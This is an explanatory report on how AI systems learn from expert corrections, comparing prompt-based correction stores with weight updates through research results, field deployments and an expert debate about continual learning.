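Apart from the web tasks, the comparison uses one small model without reasoning, and the researchers warn that the methods may rank differently with larger or reasoning models. The tests described earlier give some reason to expect this, since ACE helped DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5.1 much more than it helped small models.

### Feedback that piled up without helping

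*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most lopsided result in favor of weight updates. The system, whose name stands for "continual learning as a service", trains a model in the background while people use it and loads the new weights when they are ready.

The test had 100 scenarios, in five groups of 20. Qwen3-8B had to follow several complex rules in its instructions while a second model tried to make it break them, adjusting its approach as it went. A program checked every response. These are the percentages from nine runs:

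| Method | Success on groups not yet reached | Forgetting | Final success on all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | | | 27.2 |
| Feedback in the prompt | 28.3 | 8.9 | 24.1 |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0 | 8.3 | 43.9 |
| PPO | 37.6 | 5.4 | 49.0 |
| Self-distillation | 61.2 | 4.2 | 75.2 |

The last three rows show different ways of updating the weights. Forgetting here means the drop from the best score on a group to the final one, and the first column gives plain success rates, so neither measure matches the Berkeley formulas. The 3.1-point gap between 24.1 and 27.2 is larger than the reported spread of either figure (1.9 and 1.3 points), so the feedback clearly didn't help and may have done slight harm.

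However, this correction loop was very basic. After each scenario, the software added the opponent's message, the verdict and a comment to the prompt. Once the prompt reached 20,000 tokens, the software dropped the oldest entries, whether or not they were useful. It didn't select relevant entries or turn them into general lessons, and it didn't include the model's own successful responses. GrowPrompt, which resembles this loop, also performed worse than retrieval of correct answers in StreamBench.

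The winning system is also Fallah and colleagues' own. They searched over learning rates and other settings for the weight updates, while the prompt loop seems to have had a single configuration. None of this explains away the 51-point gap, but a playbook or retrieval of successful responses would have been a stronger baseline. They did not test a stronger model either.

The winning method, self-distillation, updates the weights but depends on in-context learning. A slowly updated copy of the model reads the feedback on an attempt in its prompt and produces a better response. Training then moves the model's weights toward what that copy would say, without giving the model the feedback. The copy benefited from reading the feedback alongside the attempt, and training spread that benefit to other scenarios. The system could also use each attempt in up to 50 training updates, and final success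 fell to 45.3% when each attempt was used only once.

### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

Weights look much worse when the thing to learn is a single fact. The first section mentioned an experiment that trains a model on 20 invented facts, one after another. In it, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, mostly used Qwen3-4B, with some checks on Qwen3-8B. One fact was about zorvathine, a metal that melts when it gets colder than −10 °C. Some questions only asked for the fact back. Others required the model to use it, for instance to work out whether a zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen. (It couldn't, since the cold would melt it.)

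The form of the training data made a large difference. When trained on the same sentence over and over, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19 facts after learning the twentieth. With 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences, it answered 46% correctly.

Whether the model retained a fact depended more on how it learned later facts than on how it learned the fact itself. In a separate run with ten later facts, the choice between repetition and variety for the later facts changed retention by 37.6 points, while the same choice for the original fact made no clear difference. The model often still had some memory of the facts it lost. Even when it could no longer answer any question about a fact, it rated the original sentence as much more likely than it had before training. Over two thirds of its wrong answers about these facts contained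 something from a fact it had learned later.

Putting the fact in the prompt worked far better. The original model scored 91% when given the relevant fact with each question, but that figure isn't comparable with the 46% because its lenient grading also accepted answers that stated the fact without settling the question. A closer comparison uses questions that require applying the fact, graded strictly, after all 20 rounds of varied training. The model got 45.6% of these right from its weights alone and 77.4% with the fact back in its prompt.

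Training also harmed other abilities. Average accuracy on a small set of general questions fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. The model also became worse at using completely new facts from its prompt, falling from 83.3% to 73.9%. A firm that keeps fine-tuning a small model this way could therefore make the model less able to use expert corrections in its prompt.

This comparison favors prompt updates. The model always received exactly the right fact and nothing else, whereas a real system would have to retrieve that fact from its stored corrections. Each round of training also used one new fact and no old ones. A firm that kept its corrections could mix old cases into every round, or retrain the original model on all of them.

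GEPA had the same handicap in the Berkeley test, where it rewrote its prompt without seeing old cases. Learning without old data is worth studying because the data may be too large or too private to keep. But a correction loop keeps its old data by design, so a firm can use it whether it updates the prompt or the weights. The firm would want to know how a well-run store of corrections compares with retraining on that same store every month, and none of these studies tests that.

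### How far each kind of learning generalizes

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Stanford created datasets of information that a model couldn't have learned in earlier training. They gave the model the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, then tested it on conclusions that follow from that information but don't appear in it.

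Suppose the data includes the sentence "Gleps are heavier than troffs" (my example). A model can usually infer that troffs are lighter than gleps if the sentence is in its prompt, but it may fail to if it has only trained on the sentence. Overall, in-context learning generalized more flexibly than fine-tuning on the same data. There were exceptions, though, and fine-tuning handled some reversals well when the facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge.

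The team also narrowed the gap by improving generalization from fine-tuning. They put the training data in a model's prompt, had the model work out what the data implied, and added those implications to the data before fine-tuning. The varied examples used by O'Neill and colleagues work in much the same way. The training data has to spell out what a fact implies before a fine-tuned model can use the fact well.

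The main experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024, so the size of the gap may have changed. For the repair firm, the result favors using the prompt for rules that the model must draw inferences from. A model told in its prompt that the heating crew handles everything attached to the boiler can work out what this means for a leaking valve, even if it has never seen a report about one. Fine-tuning on that one sentence might only teach the model to repeat it.

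### Distilling experience into the weights

If lessons are easiest to use in the prompt but take up no prompt space once they are in the weights, it makes sense to learn them in the prompt first and move them into the weights later. Madaan and colleagues had much the same idea for their store in 2022.

Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, call their version Experience Distillation. It works like this:

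1. The model tries a task several times, with the record of its earlier attempts in the prompt.
2. An informed copy of the model reads this record, often in shortened form. At each point in the old attempts, it decides what it would do now.
3. Training adjusts the weights so that the model makes the same decisions without the record.

In symbols, training minimizes

loss = −Σ log p(aₜ′ | hₜ)

where hₜ is what had happened in the attempt up to step t, and aₜ′ is the informed copy's decision at that step. The copy never carries out its new decisions, so the method needs no further attempts at the task. That matters when each attempt is expensive, as it is when an expert has to check the result.

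They tested this on in-house models at ByteDance, with coding tasks and text adventure games:

| Method | 749 coding tasks | Six games (average score) |
|---|---|---|
| No experience | 5.3% | 18.5 |
| Experience in the prompt | 76.4% | 45.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the record | 8.0% | 17.8 |
| Experience Distillation | 51.4% | 43.8 |

On the coding tasks, distillation kept 64.8% of the gain from having the record in the prompt, calculated as (51.4 − 5.3) / (76.4 − 5.3). Ordinary fine-tuning kept almost none of it, probably because the record is full of bad moves and the model learned to imitate those too. Fine-tuning on raw conversations from a correction loop could have the same problem, since they contain all the wrong answers.

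Repeating the process gave one of the clearest demonstrations that lessons learned in a prompt can build up in the weights. In another experiment on six games, the team ran five cycles, each with four attempts per game followed by one round of distillation, and discarded the old record each time. The average score rose from 7.1 to 47.0. This run began from a lower score than the one in the table, so the two aren't directly comparable.

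This result doesn't test forgetting, because every cycle included all six games, and it measures improvement on games the model had already practiced. In the terms used earlier, distillation preserved a lot of repair and a little transfer. On 494 coding tasks outside the training set, first-try success nearly doubled, from 4.6% to 8.8%, but this gain was much smaller than the one on familiar tasks.

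The method of distillation also matters. In a variant tested on two of the games, the model made its own attempts without the record, and the informed copy only graded them. This kept 9.1% of the gain on one game and 0.4% on the other, compared with over 96% for the standard method. Gou and colleagues suspect that the uninformed model rarely found the good moves, so the copy had little to reinforce. But in the experiment with invented facts, training on the model's own attempts worked better than training on the informed copy's answers. No single method seems to work for both facts and long tasks.

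### A sleep phase

In October 2026, Google Research announced another way to move recent lessons into lasting weights in *The sleep framework*. The paper behind it, *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), compares current language models to people with a form of amnesia who can't make new long-term memories. Such people remember what is in front of them and what happened long ago, but nothing in between.

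The model has parts that update at different speeds. From time to time it stops taking in new text and "sleeps" in two stages. During consolidation, it adds new weights to a slower part and trains only those to preserve what a faster part has learned, which leaves older knowledge intact. During "dreaming", it writes its own practice material, and training rewards the pieces that improve its performance.

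In one experiment, the model had to learn to translate two languages it had never seen, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in its context. In-context learning worked well with one language at a time, but when the languages came in sequence, performance fell almost to its starting level. The version with the most consolidation stages nearly matched its single-language scores, while ordinary fine-tuning caused the model to forget at least one of the languages.

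This is a good result for sleep, but it also bears on the question about separate prompts. Studying one language at a time is very close to keeping a separate prompt for each, and in-context learning did fine under those conditions. A system that stored the two sets of material separately and loaded the right one should have avoided most of the drop.

In another test, the model answered questions about passages it had read earlier and could no longer see. The untrained model got 31.9% right, and plain fine-tuning on a passage raised this only to 33.4%. The full sleep method reached 48.9%, but only 35.7% without dreaming. This fits the results on invented facts, because the practice material written during dreaming serves a similar purpose to the varied examples.

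The experiments used small models, such as an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The method also needs access to the weights and changes to the model's structure, so a firm that uses a model through an API can't use the method unless the provider builds it in. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) uses "dreaming" differently, to mean a process that helps Claude organize its memory and correct mistakes, and lists the work under context engineering.

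### Writing examples straight into the weights

One unusual hybrid involves no training. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, gave leading models the weights of a much smaller model and 16 solved examples of a task. The leading model, or editor, could run the small model up to 50 times and overwrite any of its weights, but it couldn't use gradient descent. The aim was for the small model to do the task with no examples in its prompt.

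The main tests used a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters and six simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or a country's capital. With 16 examples in its prompt, the model averaged 89.3%. Without the examples, it averaged 88.5% after Claude Fable 5.1 edited its weights and 92.6% after GPT-6 Astra did. Four kinds of fine-tuning on the same examples gave 86.5% to 88.2%. The typical edit by Fable 5.1 changed only 8,512 of the 494 million weights.

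In most runs, the editor measured how the examples shift the vectors inside the small model, then wrote that shift into the weights with a detector that applies it only to prompts in the same format. This is a practical version of the fixed weight change that Dherin and colleagues used in place of a context. Skianis and Likas also tried a simple formula based on that work, without an editor. It reached only 13%, though their implementation may have made it perform worse than it could.

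Some of the success came from what the editors already knew. They often made up extra examples, which is easy for capital cities. When they could use only the 16 examples they had been given, GPT-6 Astra's average fell to 81.0%. This lower figure is the better guide for corrections, because no editor could make up extra examples of the repair firm's customs.

Accuracy after Fable 5.1's edits also fell to 13% when the same questions were worded differently, while the unedited model with the examples in its prompt still got 89%. Telling an editor in advance that four wordings would count toward the score raised average accuracy on those four from 32% to 78%, but accuracy on five other wordings was only 20.9%.

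An editor that wrote two tasks together did as well as fine-tuning on both, but edits for different tasks rarely worked when the researchers combined them. This is a serious problem when corrections arrive one at a time, because the editor might have to start over with the whole set to add a new one, whereas a correction store needs only one more line of text.

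## Reports from systems in use

Several companies and laboratories have described correction loops they built for their own work. Unlike most of the experiments so far, these loops involve real users and experts, and descriptions of them show problems that benchmarks tend to miss. But the accounts rarely separate the effect of the corrections from the effects of other changes at the same time.

### Sorting job postings

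In 2023, the careers company Bright Network used GPT-3.5 to decide whether job postings suited recent graduates. When the model misjudged a posting, a reviewer wrote a short explanation of the flaw in its reasoning, and software stored this with the posting. When a similar posting arrived, the prompt included an instruction to address the potential mistake before answering. Clavié, Soulié and colleagues, who describe the system in *Towards Simple Hybrid Language Model Reasoning Through Human Explanations Enhanced Prompts*, report significantly fewer repeated mistakes but give no figures.

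A second step made the results worse. After the model had answered, the software searched the store for similar flawed reasoning and asked the model whether it had repeated the mistake. The model then wavered even when its first answer was right. *Human-in-the-loop Machine Translation with Large Language Model* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar problem. GPT-3.5 revised its draft translations after reading one to three past drafts with simulated corrections, and most scores fell until the team also had the model compare each draft with its revision and keep the better one.

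Bright Network's reviewers saw every posting the model accepted, but only 5% to 10% of those it rejected. If the model wrongly rejected 100 suitable jobs, they would find about five to ten of them. Corrections collected this way mostly teach the model to accept fewer postings.

### User comments at Intel

Intel's loop relies on users instead of appointed experts. In *Enhancing LLMs through human feedback* (2025), Pelc, Kamhi and colleagues collected 210 comments over a year from people who had clicked "dislike" on an answer from an internal technical assistant. A model turned the comments into factual corrections and style guidelines, and stored each with a cleaned-up version of the question. When a new question was similar enough to a stored one, the system added the stored question's corrections to the prompt.

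The team tested this on 80 reworded versions of the original questions. The search found relevant feedback for 95% of them, but the model used it in only 61% of its answers. In one case, the prompt included a user's explanation that a manufacturer used two particular models of a product and not a third, but the new answer still listed all three.

Pelc and colleagues don't report how the assistant did on these 80 questions without the feedback. They do report a comparison for 30 trivia questions about recent events, where feedback from human evaluators raised GPT-4o's average score, as graded by a model, from 3.06 to 3.91 out of 5. The system gave every comment equal weight, regardless of who wrote it or when.

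### Fixing names in transcripts

In *An Exploratory Framework for LLM-assisted Human Annotation of Speech Datasets*, Johnson, Deshpande and colleagues at JPMorganChase tried to spread a few corrections across a long document. Speech-recognition software transcribed a company's earnings call, and GPT-4o picked out ten sentences likely to contain misspelled names. A person would correct those ten, about 5% of the call, and GPT-4o would apply the same fixes to the rest. This was a 2025 test, not a working service, and the corrections came from existing reference transcripts instead of a person.

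With ten corrected sentences in the prompt, the F1 score for names rose from 87.5 to 92.4, while the overall word error rate fell only from 11.05% to 10.92%. Without those sentences, asking GPT-4o to fix all the errors raised the name score only to 88.1 and increased the word error rate to 11.80%. The corrections supplied facts the model couldn't know, such as that "Miller" was really "Mueller". Unfamiliar names that weren't in the ten sentences usually stayed wrong.

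The team also needed a safeguard against overcorrection. If GPT-4o changed a passage by more than a quarter, the software kept the original. With one way of choosing the ten sentences, removing this check raised the word error rate from 10.7% to 22.8%.

### Damage appeals at a parcel carrier

The most detailed field report comes from the Chinese carrier SF Express, where auditors approve or reject appeals over who is liable for damaged parcels. In *Trace2Policy*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model write a first set of rules from records of two auditors at work. Over eight rounds, people then sorted the system's errors by whether a rule was missing, wrong or in conflict with another, and repaired the rules. This took about 70 hours of expert time.

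Some of the findings were not in any manual. For example, the audit software displayed a parcel's current liability code, which an auditor might have just changed. A rule that treated the displayed code as the original cut accuracy from 90% to 70% in one round, until someone worked out why.

The team put all the finished rules in the prompt of Claude Opus 4.6, with no retrieval, and compared this with other approaches on 993 cases:

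| Method | Accuracy | F1 on rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every appeal | 74.6% | 0.00 |
| Opus 4.6 without the rules | 43.8% | 0.32 |
| Opus 4.6 with the rules in its prompt | 69.8% | 0.17 |
| The rules as a Python program | 79.6% | 0.50 |

The rules raised the model's accuracy by 26 points, but its accuracy was still lower than if it had approved every appeal. It also got worse at identifying appeals to reject, so much of the gain probably came from approving more often. On a separate set of 139 cases, Opus 4.6 was right 82.7% of the time without rules and 77.2% with them. Zha and colleagues think strong models sometimes follow a written rule even when their own judgment is better.

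The Python program, which made no calls to a language model, ran for 22 days and handled 3,349 cases. Its lead over the prompt doesn't prove that code is the better form, because a person kept adding to the program throughout the deployment. On 1,462 cases the team had set aside, it scored 77.3% and approving everything scored 76.6%, a difference within the margin of error. But the program did catch some of the appeals that deserved rejection.

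Even these figures may be too high. The auditors saw the system's recommendation before making the decision that counted as the right answer, and people tend to go along with recommendations they are shown.

### A medical scribe

Canvas Medical's Hyperscribe turns recordings of medical appointments into entries in the patient's chart. Clinicians sent in written comments, and engineers responded by changing prompts and other parts of the system. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of comments describing errors fell from 79% in September to 30% in December.

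However, the same paper includes a controlled test of seven versions on 823 cases, scored against criteria written by twenty clinicians. The first four versions, which included changes to prompts and output formats, had median scores between 83.3% and 84.0%. The fifth used the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and its median was 94.7%. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models improved quality more than prompt engineering did.

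The test may have missed some of what the prompt changes achieved. Many of the complaints were about thin treatment plans, which the clinicians said were especially hard to capture in scoring criteria. The comments are weak evidence too, since there were only 107 in three months and the share that mention a problem doesn't measure how often it occurs. When clinicians complained that the tool confused speakers, the engineers rewrote the prompt and also switched to a different speech-recognition provider. The complaints then fell sharply, but it isn't known which change was responsible.

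### When experts change their minds or disagree

A correction loop assumes that the expert's version is right and that the model could have produced it. Data from the medical software company Abridge suggests that the model often could not have. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied 30,000 appointments for which a model had drafted notes. They estimate that in over 45% of the notes clinicians edited, the clinicians added information the model never had, such as something they had observed but not said aloud. Other edits reflected personal taste, like a preference for bullet points.

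Jeong and colleagues found that fine-tuning on unfiltered edits taught models to add unsupported content, and that filtering the edits first avoided most of this. The edits in this test were mostly synthetic because real edits are private. They didn't test putting edits in prompts, but models imitate the examples they are given, so a store of raw edits could well have the same effect.

Experts also change their standards as they go. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade a model's answers, but they work out some of those criteria only by seeing the answers, just as teachers may regrade earlier papers after noticing a common error. The study's participants also graded inconsistently.

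Suppose the repair firm has its model draft replies to tenants. The dispatcher approves the first 30, then notices that many of them promise a visit the same day, and starts rejecting any that do. The approved drafts stay in the store as good examples. The model receives the same feedback as it would if circumstances had changed, although only the dispatcher's standard has. Shankar and colleagues suggest having people reassess old answers when their criteria change. They also warn that replacing the model can shift the criteria again, because people will be reacting to different answers.

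Later work found the same pattern, but its meaning was less clear. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), experts wrote criteria before seeing any answers, then added more afterwards, often about formatting and readability. They may have discovered what they wanted, or they may have only reacted to quirks of those answers, in which case the new criteria might not be worth applying to others.

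Different experts may not agree with each other either. Researchers often measure this with kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a κ, or agreement corrected for chance, of about 0.61 among three legal experts judging whether models' answers were lawful. Experts would reach that value if, for example, they agreed 80% of the time and would agree 49% of the time by chance (0.31 / 0.51). A majority vote gives the loop one answer to learn from, but it hides how many cases were close.

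### Correcting the graders

Cui and colleagues corrected graders, not the models that wrote those answers. Graders are models that score the output of other models, and companies use them because experts can't read everything. A corrected grader applies an expert's judgment to many more answers than the expert could check.

LangChain's *How to improve your evaluator with few-shot examples* describes a simple feedback loop in the company's LangSmith product. When a reviewer changes a grader's score, the software saves the case, the new score and the reviewer's explanation. It then adds saved cases to the grader's prompt as examples. It uses five by default and picks them at random if more are saved. The page doesn't measure the effect of adding these examples.

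Databricks tested a similar method on its product Genie Code, which writes machine-learning notebooks. In *Using MemAlign to Improve Evaluation of Traditional Machine Learning in Genie Code*, Nosov, Martinović and colleagues had experts score 50 notebooks from 1 to 3 on nine qualities and give short reasons. The grader's prompt included general rules drawn from those reasons, plus the past cases most similar to the notebook being graded. The team tested the grader only on notebooks it hadn't learned from.

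On model training, the average gap between the grader and the experts fell from 0.68 points to 0.18, equivalent to being one point off on 9 of the 50 notebooks instead of 34. The grader also improved significantly on two other qualities, but not on the remaining six. It did slightly worse on data exploration, where the experts disagreed most, though that change could be chance. The past cases mattered a lot, since the grader's improvement on handling missing data disappeared when it had only the rules.

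In the Chinese study, 50 pieces of expert feedback raised the accuracy of one grader, GPT-5.4-nano, from 94.4% to 95.6% on 249 answers. Its recall, the share of unlawful answers it caught, rose much more, from 0.591 to 0.818. The published rates are enough to recover the counts:

| | Unlawful answers caught (of 22) | False alarms | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 13 | 5 | 18 |
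| After feedback | 18 | 7 | 25 |
| Three graders voting, after feedback | 21 | 2 | 23 |

The feedback helped the single grader catch five more violations but also led it to raise two more false alarms. An estimate of how often models break the rules, based on its grades, would rise from 7.2% to 10.0%, compared with the experts' figure of 8.8%. The three-grader vote came closest, but Cui and colleagues didn't test three graders without feedback, so some of that improvement may come from voting alone.

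If a company uses this grader to choose between models, the grader's remaining mistakes will lead it to reward some unlawful answers and penalize some lawful ones. Adding another model to check the grader may not help. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that when models grade other models in a chain, a shared preference, such as for fluency over accuracy, can grow stronger at each step unless someone compares the results with human judgment.

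Graders may also follow written instructions less closely than their users assume. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers reversed the meaning of a grading criterion and left the answer unchanged, which should have reversed every verdict. The verdict reversed for only 16.8% of answers written by Gemma and 32.2% of those written by Llama. An expert who corrects a grader's criterion should therefore check that the grader's verdicts change.

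### Inspecting and removing corrections

People who oversee AI systems value a correction store mainly because they can read it. Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Gym*, based on their work at Google Cloud, that corrections outside the weights are "immediate, editable, and reversible". Their software keeps the system's original output next to the corrected one and checks how a proposed rule would affect other cases before an expert approves it. Databricks' *MemAlign* likewise lets users delete or overwrite old feedback, and updates the memory to match. Otherwise, a general rule may remain after the mistaken correction it came from is gone.

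*Case as Judge* (2026) applies this idea to content moderation. The system decides whether a new post breaks the rules by taking a vote among the labels of similar past cases. When the policy changes, moderators relabel the relevant cases and leave the models unchanged.

Traceability proved useful in a tool built at Arizona State University and the Mayo Clinic for searching tables of cancer trials. In *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), the system turned simulated corrections for 299 questions into reusable queries and short programs. On 1,201 other questions, the F1 score rose from 77.9% to 84.9%. It also rose for trials the corrections had not covered, so the system wasn't just memorizing answers.

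But on 17 questions about one class of drugs, the score fell from 100% to 5.9%, because the system had applied a rule learned for a neighboring type of question. An average over all the questions would not show this drop. The team could find the cause because the system records which rule produced each answer. They now consider it essential that an expert approve every learned rule.

Some operators don't apply corrections immediately. The customer-service system in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) sends them to a review queue and to a set of past cases used to test new versions. A case at SF Express shows why this helps. Someone replaced its 62 rules with a four-rule decision tree without the usual checks, and accuracy fell to about 67%, lower than every other method compared.

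A correction stored as text helps only when it is in the prompt. The same model will keep making the mistake in other products, and in this one whenever the search misses the right record. This is a serious limitation if the mistake is dangerous.

In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), a clinical AI fixed 73.6% of its first errors when the feedback explained the problem and the right action, but only 24.8% when the feedback just told it to reconsider. Fixing an error didn't ensure that the model's later decisions about the same patient were safe, so a reviewer has to keep checking those decisions after the correction.

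### The missing control group

Measuring the effect of corrections requires comparing the same model on the same new cases with and without them. Reports from systems in use often lack this comparison. *Bian Que* (2026), about a system that diagnoses faults in online services, reports that engineers' corrections raised the system's success rate from 94.2% to 97.1% of 104 events. But the higher figure comes from rerunning the six failed cases the engineers had corrected, three of which then succeeded. This shows that the corrections fixed some of the cases they were written for, and gives no evidence that they help with new ones.

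Models can also change during a study without the team changing them. In *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026), a teaching tool classified 9 of 12 math tasks correctly, then only 6 of the same 12 later. Adding examples to its prompt brought it back to 9. Someone who compared only the first and last results would conclude that the examples did nothing. A grader can change in the same way, and *Who Drifted* (2026) develops a method for telling whether a system got worse or its grader got stricter.

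Some of the more encouraging field results come from loops that update the models. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Airbnb made answers 8.4% more helpful this way, using feedback from customer-support staff. Companies also write most of these reports about their own systems, and they have little reason to publicize a loop that failed.

*AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the more careful designs, from Argonne National Laboratory. The team used expert corrections to improve a grader that identifies why a support chatbot gave a bad answer. They tested the grader on 150 cases, which they had fixed in advance with verdicts from three experts and kept separate from the cases they learned from. They also tried null edits, changes that should make no difference, to measure how much the results varied anyway. The grader's agreement with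 the experts rose from 108 of the 150 cases to 123. None of the resulting updates to the chatbot's documentation has gone live yet, so the effect on users is unknown.

A firm that runs a correction loop could easily do a simpler version of this, because the weights never change and it can leave the corrections out of a single prompt. The repair firm could run each new report twice, with and without the stored corrections, and have the dispatcher choose the right crew before seeing either answer.

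## Expert disagreement over whether context can replace continual learning

No experiment or field report so far has followed a strong current model through months of work on one job, where continual learning should matter most. So experts have to argue from shorter tests and comparisons with people, and several have a company or research program that depends on the answer.

### Amodei and Patel

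In *We are near the end of the exponential*, a February 2026 podcast episode, Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whether AI systems need to learn on the job. Amodei thinks they may not. In his view, training gives a model much broader knowledge than any employee has, and in-context learning works like on-the-job learning, only "a little weaker and a little short term". A million tokens can hold what a person would need days or weeks to read. He thinks broad knowledge from training and in-context learning might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", though he isn't sure.

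Patel bases his objection on his own work. When he asks a model to pick the best clips from a transcript, it does a seven-out-of-ten job, and he can't coach it to improve as he could an employee. His video editors spend months learning what he and his audience like.

Amodei pointed to coding, where unfamiliarity with a company's code isn't one of the main complaints he sees. Patel answered that coding is a special case because the codebase serves as a written memory. Amodei thought this supported his own view, since a new engineer might need six months to understand code that a model can just read into its context. He thinks a future AI editor could likewise study old interviews and past edits, and ask the staff questions.

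This narrows the disagreement to how much of a job people can write down. An editor may know things that nobody has recorded, and a correction loop gets some of them into writing, because each correction records a judgment the expert might never have stated as a rule. Patel's complaint therefore applies most to a model without such a loop. It still partly applies to a model with one, because taste in editing is spread over hundreds of small choices, and even strong models in the *LEAPS* tests did poorly at inferring patterns from long records.

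Patel also asked why companies build so many practice environments to teach models to use tools like Slack, if models can learn as they work. Amodei replied that the aim is general ability, not a list of skills. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow range of literary text and generalized badly, and models generalized better only when GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the web. He expects broader practice to improve generalization in the same way. That explains why the training is varied, but it leaves open how well a deployed model can learn a job unlike anything it practiced.

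Both men have interests in this debate. Anthropic sells access to models with fixed weights, so Amodei benefits if customers believe these models are enough. But he also said that Anthropic is working on continual learning and has a good chance of solving it within a year or two, so he could benefit either way. Patel's podcast has AI companies as sponsors. One sponsor of that episode, Labelbox, supplies the kind of training tasks he was questioning, so its sponsorship gave him a reason, if anything, not to make his argument. In the sponsor notes for *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, from September 2026, Patel writes that his team uses an AI assistant, Grok Bot, to match his notes on a rough cut to the right moments in the interview, while a human editor still makes the cuts.

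### How much experience fits in a prompt

Part of the case for long context is a calculation of how many days of work fit in the window. If a day's work comes to 30,000 tokens, a 15-million-token window holds 500 days, long enough for a newcomer to learn a job well. Epoch AI assumes that a person reads 30,000 tokens a day and also thinks for six hours at the speed of speech, which adds 45,000 words, or about 60,000 tokens. It rounds the total up to 100,000 tokens a day, or 36 million a year. At this rate, the 15-million-token window holds 150 days and a million-token window holds ten.

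Most of the tokens Epoch AI counts are thoughts, though. A model can generate its own thoughts, but it can't access an expert's unless the expert writes them down or says them aloud.

Amodei calls longer context windows an engineering problem. The developer has to train the model on longer contexts and then store each user's key-value cache in memory. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the cache for 15 million tokens would take up about 2 terabytes. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips, has about 14 terabytes of fast memory, enough for seven such users at most. Serving contexts this long is possible but expensive, and a larger model would usually need more memory per token.

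Patel countered that context windows grew from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 and then stayed in roughly the same range, and that users report worse answers when contexts get much longer. Amodei suggested that answers can get worse when a company trains a model on shorter contexts than it later offers. Ten months later, Anthropic's newest models still have a million-token window, but that doesn't refute Amodei's claim about what engineers could build.

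Epoch AI also considers the objection that a written summary loses much of how people do a task. It suggests that a model could spend idle time connecting new information to what it already has, or store its experience in a trained key-value cache instead of text. A trained cache would hold more detail, but an expert couldn't read it or correct it line by line. It would also require training, so it is hard to call this purely learning from context.

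### Notes for the next copy

Keeping notes takes much less room than keeping everything. In this version of the argument, the model writes short memories and longer documentation after each task. The memories go into every later prompt, and the documentation goes into files the model can search when needed.

Suppose half of a million-token context window is reserved for the current task and the other half holds notes from earlier tasks. If the model does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes after each, the second half fills up in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which inherits the notes and compresses them. Each new model therefore has more general ability than the last and still has the job-specific knowledge in the notes.

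Memory features already work somewhat like this, with mixed results. Writing a good note is hard because the model has to predict what information a new instance will lack and how it will interpret the note. Models also bring up old notes when they aren't relevant.

Developers could train models both to write notes and to use them. They would have a model write notes after a task, give the notes to a fresh copy, and reward the model for how well the copy does on similar and unrelated tasks, with a penalty for long notes. The unrelated tasks would teach the model to ignore notes that don't apply. This proposal would need testing.

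The plan's weakness is that it still depends on changing weights. A firm might avoid updating them itself, but a developer has to train each new model. If the time between versions shrank from 50 days to an hour, and each version absorbed what its predecessors had learned, the result would be continual learning by any definition.

### Information and new ability

The strongest critics think that notes and long context windows help a model keep track of information but don't let it build new ways of understanding. Their example of real continual learning is AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program that started from random weights and became an expert at chess and Go by playing itself. They argue that no set of notes could let a 15-year-old skip the 20 years it takes to become a world expert in a field, and that no prompt could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

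They also have a technical argument:

1. A transformer watches another network learn a video game over a million training steps, and learns to predict its moves.
2. Someone then freezes the transformer's weights and asks it to play, improving over time as the other network did.
3. To do so, it would have to work out, with its own weights fixed, what happens when another network changes its weights again and again.
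4. In-context learning can imitate a few such steps, but imitating millions of them is impractical. The only realistic way to get the result is to run the other learning process itself, which changes weights.

One reply is that transformers with fixed weights can learn for longer than this suggests. The small model that Anand and colleagues trained kept learning well beyond the length of its training sequences. But it only had to keep track of four forecasters, a much simpler task than learning a new game.

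Another reply relies on the Bayesian account of in-context learning. If that account is roughly right, a model might learn well from its prompt until it ran out of capacity, and a developer could then train what it had learned into the weights and start again. The critics answer that a truly new field lies outside the set of ideas the model can consider, and that the second step still updates the weights.

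A third, more philosophical reply is that if today's frozen models lack real understanding, as critics think, freezing can't be the reason. A model that gained real understanding by updating its weights would still understand if someone froze it the next day. This seems right about what a frozen model can know, but it doesn't address the claim about what the model can learn after that.

Researchers could test who is right by giving a model a textbook on a field unlike anything in its training data, then asking it to criticize and extend the field. The critics expect the model to fail, even with the whole book in its prompt. *CL-bench* is the closest to this of the tests described earlier. Its low scores on long contexts give the critics some support, although the best model there, GPT-5.1, is no longer current.

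Most correction loops require much less than this. The repair firm's boiler rule is only information, so the firm's loop would work just as well even if the critics are right about new fields of science.

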